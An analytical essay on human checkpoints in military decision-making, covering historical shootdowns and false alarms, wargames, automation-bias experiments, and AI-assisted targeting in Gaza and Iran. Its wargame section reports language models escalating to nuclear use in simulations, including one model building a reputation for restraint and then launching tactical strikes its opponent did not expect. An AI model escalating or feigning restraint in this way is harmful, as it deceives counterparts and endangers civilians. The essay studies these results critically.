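The captain had meant to fire when the airliner was 20 nautical miles away but waited until it was about 10 away, which at its speed gave him roughly another minute and a half. The reports reaching him were still wrong, so the extra time made no difference. Software that compared the crew's spoken reports with its own track of the aircraft could have caught the mistake almost at once. The case therefore supports checking the evidence, but it doesn't support trusting human judgement over a machine's.

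The lesson the Navy drew from the Stark probably made the captain who later shot down the airliner more willing to fire. That can't be the whole explanation, since other ships in the Gulf had the same instructions and didn't shoot down airliners. The commander of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, watched the same aircraft and concluded that it was no threat.

### Patriot in 2003 and flight 752

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery's system classified a British Tornado bomber returning to Kuwait as an incoming missile, and the battery shot it down, killing both crew members. The operators had about a minute to decide and no link to other units that might have recognised the plane. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

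In the 2003 Iraq war, coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, while Iraq fired around 20 missiles. Nearly everything a Patriot radar detected was friendly. A rule suited to a battery under heavy missile attack was a bad one in those conditions, and commanders could have worked this out before the war began.

Iran made a similar mistake on 8 January 2020. It had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier, and its air defences were expecting retaliation. Minutes after Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 left Tehran, an Iranian unit shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. According to Iran, the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign its radar, so the airliner seemed to be approaching from the wrong direction. The operator tried to reach his superiors for approval, couldn't get through, and fired anyway. A senior commander said the operator had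 ten seconds to decide.

That operator was supposed to wait for approval before firing. An approval rule that lapses when the radio fails is weakest in war, when radios fail most often. But the ten seconds should not be the main focus, because Iran's leaders had about four hours after their own attack to close the airspace to civilian flights and left it open. Like the captain of the Stark, they had ample time to make an earlier decision but did not use it.

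### Israel in October 1973

Waiting can also be a deliberate choice that costs lives. Early on 6 October 1973, a Mossad source warned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, asked Prime Minister Golda Meir to let the air force strike first and to call up the reserves in full. She approved a large mobilisation but refused the strike, because she thought Israel would need American help and wouldn't get it if it had started the war. Egypt and Syria attacked at two that afternoon.

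Israel lost more than 2,500 soldiers in under three weeks, but it also got the American help Meir had wanted. The United States began a huge airlift of weapons on 14 October, and Congress later approved $2.2 billion in emergency aid. We cannot know whether Washington would have refused this help after an Israeli first strike, but Meir had good reason to fear it would.

The strike might not have saved many of those soldiers. It would have hit Syria and left the Egyptian army free to cross the Suez Canal, and cloud over the Golan Heights was already limiting the targets. The late mobilisation probably caused far more deaths. Israel's defence plan assumed at least 48 hours' warning, but the army had about ten. Signs of an attack had been building for days, but the head of military intelligence had judged war unlikely. Elazar had pressed for a costly partial mobilisation that spring for a war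 that did not come, which made the next warning easier to dismiss.

In the first-strike model, Israel stood to lose fairly little by being struck first in 1973, because it held the Sinai desert as a buffer. In 1967 it had no such buffer and attacked first. A government with less room to retreat might reasonably have chosen differently from Meir.

### The trouble with near-misses

These cases cannot show how often haste or delay turns out well, because of how they were selected. The nuclear false alarms all ended without a launch, since one that led to a launch would be recorded as a war. The shootdowns are all failures because nobody holds an inquiry when a ship's crew lets an airliner pass.

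The alarms also test only whether officers mistake a false warning for an attack. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences of American warning officers in the 18 months to June 1980, nearly seven a day, and another 147 about possible threats. None involved a real attack. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter of seven false alarms since 1960, all of which the NORAD commander had assessed correctly. An officer who always answered "no attack" would have had the same perfect record, so it doesn't show whether officers would have recognized a real one.

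A long list of escapes is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A Chatham House study, reported in the Taipei Times (2014), listed 13 occasions since 1962 on which somebody nearly used nuclear weapons. It found that individuals had sometimes "saved the day", often by disobeying protocol. If each occasion had carried a 5 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of escaping all 13 would have been about 51 percent. At 20 percent each, it would still have been over 5 percent. The 13 escapes could therefore mean that the incidents were almost harmless or that people were rather lucky, so the list can't help us choose between Podvig's view of Petrov and the more alarming one.

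Many of the details are also uncertain. Podvig found almost no documents on Soviet accidents, and most of the information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In a popular American story, Brzezinski learned by phone at three in the morning on 9 November 1979 that 2,200 missiles were coming, and he was a minute from calling Carter when another call cancelled the alarm. The story comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski, and historians have since questioned it. Officials, by contrast, had an incentive to play down the danger. Brown had to reassure a president, and his reports stress how well everything had worked.

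Nobody knows how these crises would have ended at a different pace. The air strike Kennedy considered might have ended the Cuban crisis without a nuclear war, and a slower July 1914 might have led to the same war in September. The false alarms also came when an officer could plausibly think that nobody would attack that day. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the American ones could have gone much worse during a serious crisis or alongside a Soviet missile test. The false alarms are therefore limited evidence of how well a checkpoint would work in a crisis, when it would matter most.

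Part of the pattern holds despite these doubts, because it depends on how each mistake happened and not on how common such mistakes are. Extra time helped when people used it to consult a source that could contradict the first one, as the American warning crews did. It helped little on the Vincennes, where nobody corrected the reports. Several of the worst cases, including the Stark, the Patriots and flight 752, depended on decisions that people could have made hours or even weeks earlier.

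The cases also suggest treating precautions differently from attacks. Starting bomber engines or calling up reserves quickly usually does far less harm than being caught unprepared, and a government can reverse either step. Bombing Cuba or firing at an unidentified aircraft is irreversible, so taking a few minutes to check matters much more. July 1914 shows the danger of relying too heavily on this distinction. Russia's leaders could tell themselves that mobilising was only a precaution, but German planners, who had to beat France before Russia was ready, could not safely treat it as one.

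## What have wargames and experiments found?

A real crisis happens only once, so nobody can find out whether the captain of the Vincennes would have done better with more information, or Kennedy with less time. In a wargame, researchers can give two groups the same crisis, change one thing for one group, and compare the results. To measure the value of human delay, they would change the length of the human checkpoint. Studies of AI and escalation have mostly examined other things, such as fast machines, uncertainty about a rival's software, and games with a fixed last turn, so their results bear on delay only indirectly.

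### Games with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory 2020 RAND report, drew on a wargame about AI and autonomous weapons in which the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. One exploratory game can show that this is possible, but not how often it would happen or whether a compulsory pause would have prevented it.

The players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve. In a crisis, a navy could do this by switching its patrol drones from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop control. But keeping a human checkpoint may then look like hesitation, so a government might drop a review even when it had ample time for it.

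According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) found in survey experiments that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. This fits Schelling's view that an opponent gains nothing by testing the nerve of an automatic system. A state that insists on human control may therefore find it harder to make some threats credible. But the extra credibility comes from a higher risk of a war nobody wants, and survey respondents don't face that risk.

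*Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment that CSIS ran in early 2023. The 29 players, who each had at least ten years' experience in national security, advised a fictional nuclear power, Green State, whose ally was in a dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. CSIS split the players at random between two rooms and gave them identical briefings, except that only one room knew how far Purple had adopted AI. CSIS scripted Purple to escalate in each of the three rounds, whatever the players did.

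In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, which ranged from diplomacy to military moves. The choices didn't differ significantly between the two rooms. Most players combined several kinds of pressure, and players in both rooms looked for ways to calm the crisis. CSIS took this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. The two rooms differed in what they knew about a rival's AI, not in how fast they had to decide. No software on either side acted before the players had finished talking. The groups were also small. If half of one room had made a certain choice, about 95 percent of the other would have had to make it for a standard test to detect the difference reliably. The players in each room discussed the crisis together, which probably made their choices more alike and the effective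 sample even smaller.

The players' discussions are more useful evidence about delay. Those who knew about Purple's AI wanted more surveillance flights but worried that its automated warning system might misread them. Those who didn't know wanted more diplomatic contact, so that each side would understand what the other's software did. Both groups wanted to talk to people in the other government, which takes time that a very fast crisis might not allow. CSIS also concluded that ignorance of a rival's algorithms does make escalation more likely once the two sides are fighting.

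### Twenty-one games between AI models

Payne, a professor of defence studies at King's College London, replaced the human players with three language models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, one with better technology and the other with a larger army.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, which could differ from what it had announced. Both models chose at the same time. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for full nuclear war, with a tactical nuclear strike on a military target at 450, but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

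Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games in all. Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won.

| Model | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, deadline | Times it reached full nuclear war |
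|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 2, both through the accident rule |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 1, by choice |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without a deadline, the median of its highest action in each game was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward). With a deadline, the median was 900, between threatening the enemy's cities and a final warning before a strategic strike. Claude's median was about 850 with or without one, so deadlines didn't make every model more aggressive.

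The models went through the same steps on every turn, with or without a deadline, so the deadline did not rush them. It mattered because it created a final turn. An opponent can respond on turn 6 to a nuclear strike on turn 5 of 40, but it cannot respond to a strike on the last turn.

Payne's scoring rules added to this incentive. On each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the more aggressive option, in proportion to the gap between the two options. A model that was behind on the last turn would lose unless it out-escalated its rival. Threats against cities earned their full value only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave the models another reason to use one.

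In one game, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns. On turn 18 it threatened nuclear force but launched only a conventional assault. On turn 19 it chose several tactical nuclear strikes. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted that it would stop at all-out conventional war.

Real deadlines often combine a last turn with a shortage of time to think, as Austria-Hungary's 48-hour ultimatum to Serbia did. Payne's games have a last turn but no shortage of time. They give reason to worry that any pause with a known start or end could produce a magnet effect, but they don't show what happens when an adviser has five minutes instead of an hour.

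Even the effect of the last turn is uncertain, because Payne built the deadlines into particular stories. The model read in one that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation, and in another that its regime would be destroyed and "all options must be considered". The stories without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories, though he thinks the deadlines were responsible.

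The best evidence for his view is a contest over mineral deposits, which had a 15-turn deadline but no threat to anyone's survival. GPT-5.2's highest actions there scored between 450 and 725, compared with 125 to 450 in the open-ended games, but that comparison includes only two games with a deadline. The win rates also come from few games. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games but none of the four open-ended ones. If the deadline had made no difference, a player with six wins in 12 games would have won none of those four about 3 percent of the time.

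Models reached full nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it, on the fourth turn of a game that began with warnings of an imminent attack. The other two times, GPT-5.2 reached it through a rule meant to simulate accidents, which gave any nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of moving up the scale by one to three steps. The opponent never learned that this was unintended. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other. The strikes were not restrained, but they fell far short of destroying the enemy's capital.

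The accident rule represented miscommunication, unauthorised action and technical failure. Requiring a person to confirm each order before it took effect might catch a garbled message or a faulty system, but it wouldn't stop an officer who ignored the approval rule. The games didn't include this check, so they can't show how many of the accidents it would have prevented.

### The models or the rules?

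Earlier experiments had suggested that language models tend to escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Schneider, Juan-Pablo Rivera and others (2024) had five models act for simulated countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) ran a fictional US-China crisis with both language models and 107 national-security experts. According to Payne, Lamparth's team found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

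This concern is older than language models. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, cites a 2021 study that found nuclear use more common in wargames with heavy computer automation. But those games may also differ from others in many other ways, so the automation may not be the cause.

Payne reported that in 95 percent of his games, at least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon. King's College London's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage for nuclear signalling, a much milder act.

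*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures. The researchers asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

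Part of the gap arises because each game includes many choices. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two models together made about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 1.9 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 45 percent of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap could come from Payne's rules, the particular models, or each side reacting to the other, which single questions don't test.

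The same arithmetic applies to military tempo. Suppose one automated decision in 10,000 would start a serious clash. A force that makes ten such decisions a day has about a 3 percent chance of a clash in a month. At 100 a day, the chance is about 26 percent. A force that makes more decisions in the same time therefore has to make each one safer to keep its overall risk the same.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, explain these results by pointing to the text that models learn from, which includes a great deal about threats and resolve and much less about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their doubts usually stay private. Panda and Reddie think games between models are evidence about models and offer little insight into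 how people would behave in a crisis.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the escalation comes from the games themselves. The researchers, who work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI models play two nuclear states in a crisis over a border dispute. The models set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

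League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they don't know whether the free choice of moves or the lack of set goals made the difference. Payne's menu of moves is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it included eight ways to make concessions and no model ever chose one. A scoring rule that rewarded the more aggressive side on every turn seems a likelier cause. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with a single model to settle the question. Their games are the closest thing to a re-test of Payne's findings, but the set-up was different. Developers have since replaced all three of his models with newer ones, which may behave differently.

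Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame run with language models should inform military planning or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. One danger is that the model judging the results can escalate the conflict even if the players don't. In Schneider and Rivera's simulation, a language model updated the state of the world after each day, so some of the escalation could have come from its account of events.

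### Does more thinking make a model more cautious?

Advocates of human deliberation assume that people who stop to think will make fewer disastrous choices. Researchers have tested a similar idea on language models by telling them what to consider before acting, with mixed results.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. Eight simulated countries interacted for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions. The researchers ran the simulation ten times with each set of instructions and scored how far each country escalated. The average score was 6.37 with the standard instructions. It fell by 28 percent when they told the model to write down privately how it would pursue its aims while reducing the risk of an unwanted reaction. When they told it to write about ways to de-escalate, the score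 fell by 57 percent and nuclear actions disappeared.

Lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is, also reduced the score by 48 percent without adding any deliberation. A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8 percent, which suggests that telling a model about the danger does less than making it plan around the danger. These results come from one small model, and the researchers didn't measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their aims.

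*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports the opposite effect from asking for more written analysis. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons. Each model chose only the final move, after nine rounds of rising tension. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win and didn't mention civilians or ethics. A launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation.

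When its country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs. When Touchent told it to write out all its analysis in English, it launched in 93 percent. It launched in 37 percent when told to do the analysis in Japanese, with the other instructions still in English, and in 7 percent when everything was in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English unless its country was losing, while GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every version.

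A plausible explanation is that more analysis carries a model further in whatever direction it has started. In the English runs without the extra instruction, Claude Sonnet launched in one of the 13 cases where it brought up moral considerations and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent can't tell whether the moral language caused the restraint, since the model produced both together. Reasoning effort is the closest thing a model has to time for thought, and he set it low for every model that could reason at length, so the experiment doesn't show whether more effort would have changed the results.

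These results suggest that what people consider during a pause may matter more than the pause itself. A staff that spends five minutes on how to win could easily become more committed to attacking, while one that considers what else could explain the warning may discover that the alarm is false. It is uncertain whether results from models apply to people, but the American crews who checked the direct sensor feed in 1979 and 1980 were asking whether something else could explain the warnings.

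The models' answers also vary from one attempt to the next. Jensen and colleagues found that in the escalation scenarios, all five attempts at a question gave the same answer only 43 percent of the time. A commander who asks once sees one confident recommendation and none of this variation. Software could ask five times within seconds and send any split result to a person for closer review, so that people spend their time where it is most needed.

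Agreement wouldn't prove the answer was right, however. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it, which gives the same wrong weight every time. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation in the game. A second model from another developer would be a better check, though it may have been trained on many of the same texts.

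A reviewer who sees one recommendation at a time could also miss a gradual change. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with three models. On a casualty scale, the average civilian harm the models accepted rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Drinkall didn't vary the speed of the conflict, and the increase may reflect a worsening war. But if the trend follows the number of turns, a faster campaign would reach the higher levels of harm sooner, and a reviewer would need to compare each new strike with those approved weeks earlier to notice the change.

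### Testing the pause itself

None of these experiments varied how long people had to wait before approving an action. The Air Force's DASH trials measured how quickly people could plan, but they did not include a rival government that might panic.

A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could show officers a warning of an attack, real for some and false for others, and let them respond at once, after five minutes or half an hour later. Some of those who waited would also get a second, independent source, which would separate the value of time from the value of better information. The researchers would have to count missed attacks as well as mistaken strikes.

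The test would need many more people than most wargames have. Suppose 30 percent of officers fire on a false warning when they have to answer at once, and a pause halves that to 15 percent. To detect the difference reliably, researchers would need about 120 officers in each group facing a false warning. Five groups would require 600 officers, plus another 600 to face real attacks. Giving each officer several warnings would reduce the number needed, but officers would soon learn to expect false alarms.

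That experiment would still cover only one side of a crisis. To test whether a pause tempts a rival to strike during it, researchers would need a live opponent who knows about the pause and can exploit it. CSIS's players had no such opponent, because Purple State followed a script.

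## When does a human checkpoint add judgement, and when only delay?

Even without such an experiment, probability theory shows that a second look can help only if the reviewer is able to disagree with the machine and is not prone to the same mistakes.

### A second look at the same evidence

Suppose an attack is under way on one occasion in 10,000, and a warning system catches 99 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 percent of the occasions when there is no attack. Out of a million occasions, 100 are attacks, and the system catches 99 of them. It also raises false alarms on 9,999 of the other 999,900. So 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1 percent, are real. Many people would guess 99 percent, because they confuse the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks that the system catches.

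A second system that is just as accurate, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks and wrongly confirm about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. When both systems report an attack, the chance that it is real is 98 in 198, or about 50 percent. A third independent check that also reported an attack would raise that chance to 99 percent.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly. The odds of an attack after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely that evidence is during an attack than at other times. An alarm is 99 times as likely during an attack, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds by 99. A reviewer who always agrees with the machine would agree whether or not there was an attack, so the reviewer's agreement multiplies the odds by 1. The chance of an attack stays at 1 percent, and the review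 only delays the response.

Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. Let c be the share of alarms on which the reviewer copies the machine, and suppose the reviewer checks the rest properly, with 99 percent accuracy. The multiplier is then

(c + 0.99(1 − c)) / (c + 0.01(1 − c)).

| How often the reviewer copies the machine | Chance of an attack when both say there is one |
|---|---|
| Never | 50% |
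| 1 alarm in 100 | 33% |
| 1 alarm in 10 | 8% |
| 1 alarm in 2 | 2% |
| Always | 1% |

Even occasional copying makes a reviewer much less useful, because a careful reviewer confirms so few false alarms that a few careless agreements outnumber the honest mistakes. An expert who copies half the time is less useful than a mediocre reviewer who never does. Confirmation from a reviewer who recognises only 80 percent of attacks and wrongly confirms 20 percent of false alarms still multiplies the odds of an attack by four, which raises its chance to about 4 percent. But that reviewer would also dismiss one real attack in five. By comparison, requiring two good checks to agree raises the share of missed attacks only from 1 percent to 2.

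Agreement between sensors that share a fault is not independent confirmation, and neither is agreement from a reviewer who copies. In 1979, NORAD's screens all showed the same attack because they were all displaying one simulation.

People can also judge how likely an attack was before the alarm, as Petrov did. If an attack is under way on one occasion in 100, as might be true in a severe crisis, one alarm makes an attack 50 percent likely and two independent alarms make it 99 percent likely. An officer who misjudges the political situation can therefore misinterpret an alarm from a reliable sensor.

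Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that AI would give leaders more time to consider a nuclear warning. A very accurate system can still be wrong, its developers often can't explain a particular output, and it can make mistakes that no person would make. Officers would have to check every warning, which could use up the time saved. But officers had to check warnings from older systems too. If AI detects a launch four minutes sooner and its warnings take three minutes longer to check, they still gain a minute. Human review is also more likely to be useful if people and machines make different mistakes.

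### How readily people defer

Psychologists have found in experiments that people often copy the advice they are given. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the general public, so the study doesn't show how trained officers behave, but it suggests that a short course on AI could move an officer from too little trust to too much.

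Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested military cadets in *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral Decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*. The cadets played drone operators weighing the presence of enemies against the risk to civilians. They made decisions without AI, with an AI that leaned towards attacking, and with a cautious AI. The AI's advice swayed their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and the cadets reported feeling less responsible with either system.

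*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports the most worrying result. Volunteers briefly saw images of targets, classified each as enemy or civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's disagreements were random, yet the volunteers reversed their judgement in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50. They had no military training and the images were deliberately hard to read, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a headquarters. But they had made up their own minds before hearing the robot, which should have made bad advice easier to resist. A targeting officer who sees the software's recommendation first doesn't have that protection.

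Amoroso and colleagues offer several explanations for this deference to software. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see. They give more weight to evidence in front of them than to evidence they would have to look for. Subordinates copy superiors who approve quickly. An officer who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong will probably take the blame, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software.

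Training and habit can reduce the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, compares the US Army's Patriot crews with the Navy's Aegis crews, who use broadly similar air defence technology, and traces their different degrees of reliance on automation to the two services' training and doctrine. That is encouraging, since doctrine is easier to change than human psychology, but the Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, was also an Aegis ship.

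### Twenty seconds in Gaza

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli army used software to help choose targets in Gaza. Much of what outsiders know comes from two magazines, +972 and Local Call, which interviewed intelligence officers anonymously. They described a system called Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants, and another called the Gospel, which proposed buildings. According to one account, output rose "from 50 targets a year to 100 targets a day", a 730-fold increase.

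People still had to approve the targets. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. Another said there was no time to investigate a target in depth and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. According to the magazines, about 10 percent of the people Lavender marked had only a loose connection to militant groups or none.

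Israel's army rejected this account in April 2024. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and check that it meets the legal definition.

The army described its rules and the officers described what they did, so both may be partly right. Approval records could settle much of the disagreement, since they would show how long each review lasted and what the analyst opened before approving. Without them, the 20-second figure remains an allegation by a few people and may describe only part of the war.

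If the figure is accurate, though, the review could catch few mistakes. Suppose software marks 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them, ten of whom are women. Checking only that each target is male would take about five and a half hours and leave 90 mistakes among 990 names, or 9 percent. A more thorough reviewer who rejected 80 percent of the mistakes and 5 percent of the correct names would leave 20 mistakes among 875 names, or about 2 percent. At half an hour per name, that would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people.

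The targets also don't seem to have required such haste. The magazines reported that a further program, called Where's Daddy, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home. A man who has gone home for the night will usually be there for hours, so there would often have been time for a half-hour review. Amoroso and colleagues call this an "induced" scarcity of time, because commanders create it by pressing people to keep up with the machine. They contrast it with nuclear warning, where the missile's flight time sets the limit.

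They go on to argue that a known 10 percent error rate made unlawful strikes virtually certain and breached the rules protecting civilians. That conclusion is premature, because the 10 percent applies to the list and not necessarily to the strikes, and nobody has published the error rate of lists that Israeli analysts drew up without the software. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, but not to have perfect information. The case against a 20-second review is that a longer one was apparently feasible.

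### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Iranian state media put the death toll at 182.

The missile was almost certainly American. In May the campaign's commander, Admiral Cooper, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the UN mission reached the same conclusion in September and judged the strike a war crime. The mission's standard was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the proof a criminal court would need.

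The mission found that US forces had aimed at the school building, and it rejected the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring military site had gone astray, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) on the campaigning site Antiwar.com. It named the crime as an indiscriminate attack, and Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) describes the finding as one of recklessness. American officials have given reporters a consistent account anonymously, saying planners believed the building still belonged to a Revolutionary Guards naval base.

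The evidence against that belief was easy to find. An analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) showed that the school had gained separate entrances by early 2016. Its outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. The New York Times (2026) reported that the target file may have been so old because the Defense Intelligence Agency had long concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, and paid less attention to Iran's navy.

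Any number of reviewers opening the same file would have seen a naval base and approved the strike. One recent image would have helped more than all of them. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions. The building had stood there for years and could not be moved, so a check before the war would not have delayed the strike.

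The most damaging allegation is that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the targeting databases that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date, as CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. If this is right, the software correctly flagged the need for a second look, and people with the authority to order one chose not to.

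Cohen's sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not published its own account. An American official told him the inquiry was taking so long because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Associated Press (2026) found that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school site, but by July, more than 120 days after the strike, there was still no final account.

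AI's part in the strike is much less clear. The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other data software had caused the mistake. It also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven to identify points of interest but doesn't create targets directly. Amnesty International asked investigators to establish how AI might have contributed at each step. Some news outlets have reported that Maven was directly involved in proposing the site, but the Pentagon has published nothing to confirm or refute this.

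In October the retired general David Petraeus said that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). His belief was an informed guess, since the inquiry was still unpublished.

In Congress, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing on 16 September, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), could not establish what had happened inside the targeting process because none of its five witnesses represented the Pentagon. They came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses warned human approval might not be enough to guarantee control when software shortens the time to intervene.

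AI could have contributed to the mistake even if no model suggested the school. Software that lets a staff prepare 1,000 strikes for the first day also creates 1,000 files to verify, and if the target list grows faster than the staff can check it, more strikes will rest on old errors. But a staff working by hand could have made the same error with the same file. Even if the Pentagon's inquiry finds that Maven played no part, commanders in the Minab strike still chose speed over a check they had time to make.

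### What a reviewer needs

To add judgement, reviewers need evidence from outside the system that produced the recommendation and enough time to examine it. Comparing a building with a recent satellite image might take five minutes, while establishing whether a man is a militant could take days. A flat rule of two minutes per target would be too long when the target is the first missile in a salvo and far too short when it is a suspected militant.

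A minimum review time also does little without a limit on the number of targets. A reviewer who receives 100 targets in an eight-hour shift has just under five minutes for each, with no breaks. With 500 targets, that falls to less than a minute. A commander facing that queue has to add reviewers, postpone strikes or accept shallower checks, and should make that choice openly instead of leaving tired staff to skim.

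Reviewers must also have the authority to refuse, and be able to use it without harming their careers. Let R be the personal cost to an officer of refusing a target that later proves genuine, and A the personal cost of approving one that proves to be civilian. An officer who cared only about those costs would refuse when the chance of a mistake exceeded

R / (A + R).

If wrongly refusing a strike and wrongly approving one are equally bad for the officer, the officer refuses when the chance that the target is civilian is above 50 percent. If wrongly refusing is five times as bad, because the officer can blame the software for a wrongly approved strike, the threshold rises to 83 percent. Most officers care about more than their careers, but incentives like these push them toward approving too many strikes. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified,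 requires attackers in doubt to presume that a school or a house is civilian.

Cohen's reporting suggests how staff might come to fear giving unwelcome answers. In 2025 a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment contradicted President Trump's claim about the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director was later fired. According to Cohen's sources, by early July the agency had still not been ordered to do its usual in-depth review of the Minab strike, partly because leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of that episode. A US official said instead that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the review. An analyst who noticed the firing might well hesitate to tell a commander that a target file is wrong.

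A targeting staff could test whether its reviewers are exercising judgement by giving them files that contain known errors, provided the software removes those files before anyone can fire. Airport security agencies test screeners in a similar way, by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans. The useful measure is the gap between how often reviewers reject bad files and how often they reject good ones. If they rejected 10 percent of both, the target list would be no more accurate than before, although the rejections would look like healthy scepticism in a monthly report.

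### Is human control hollow without these conditions?

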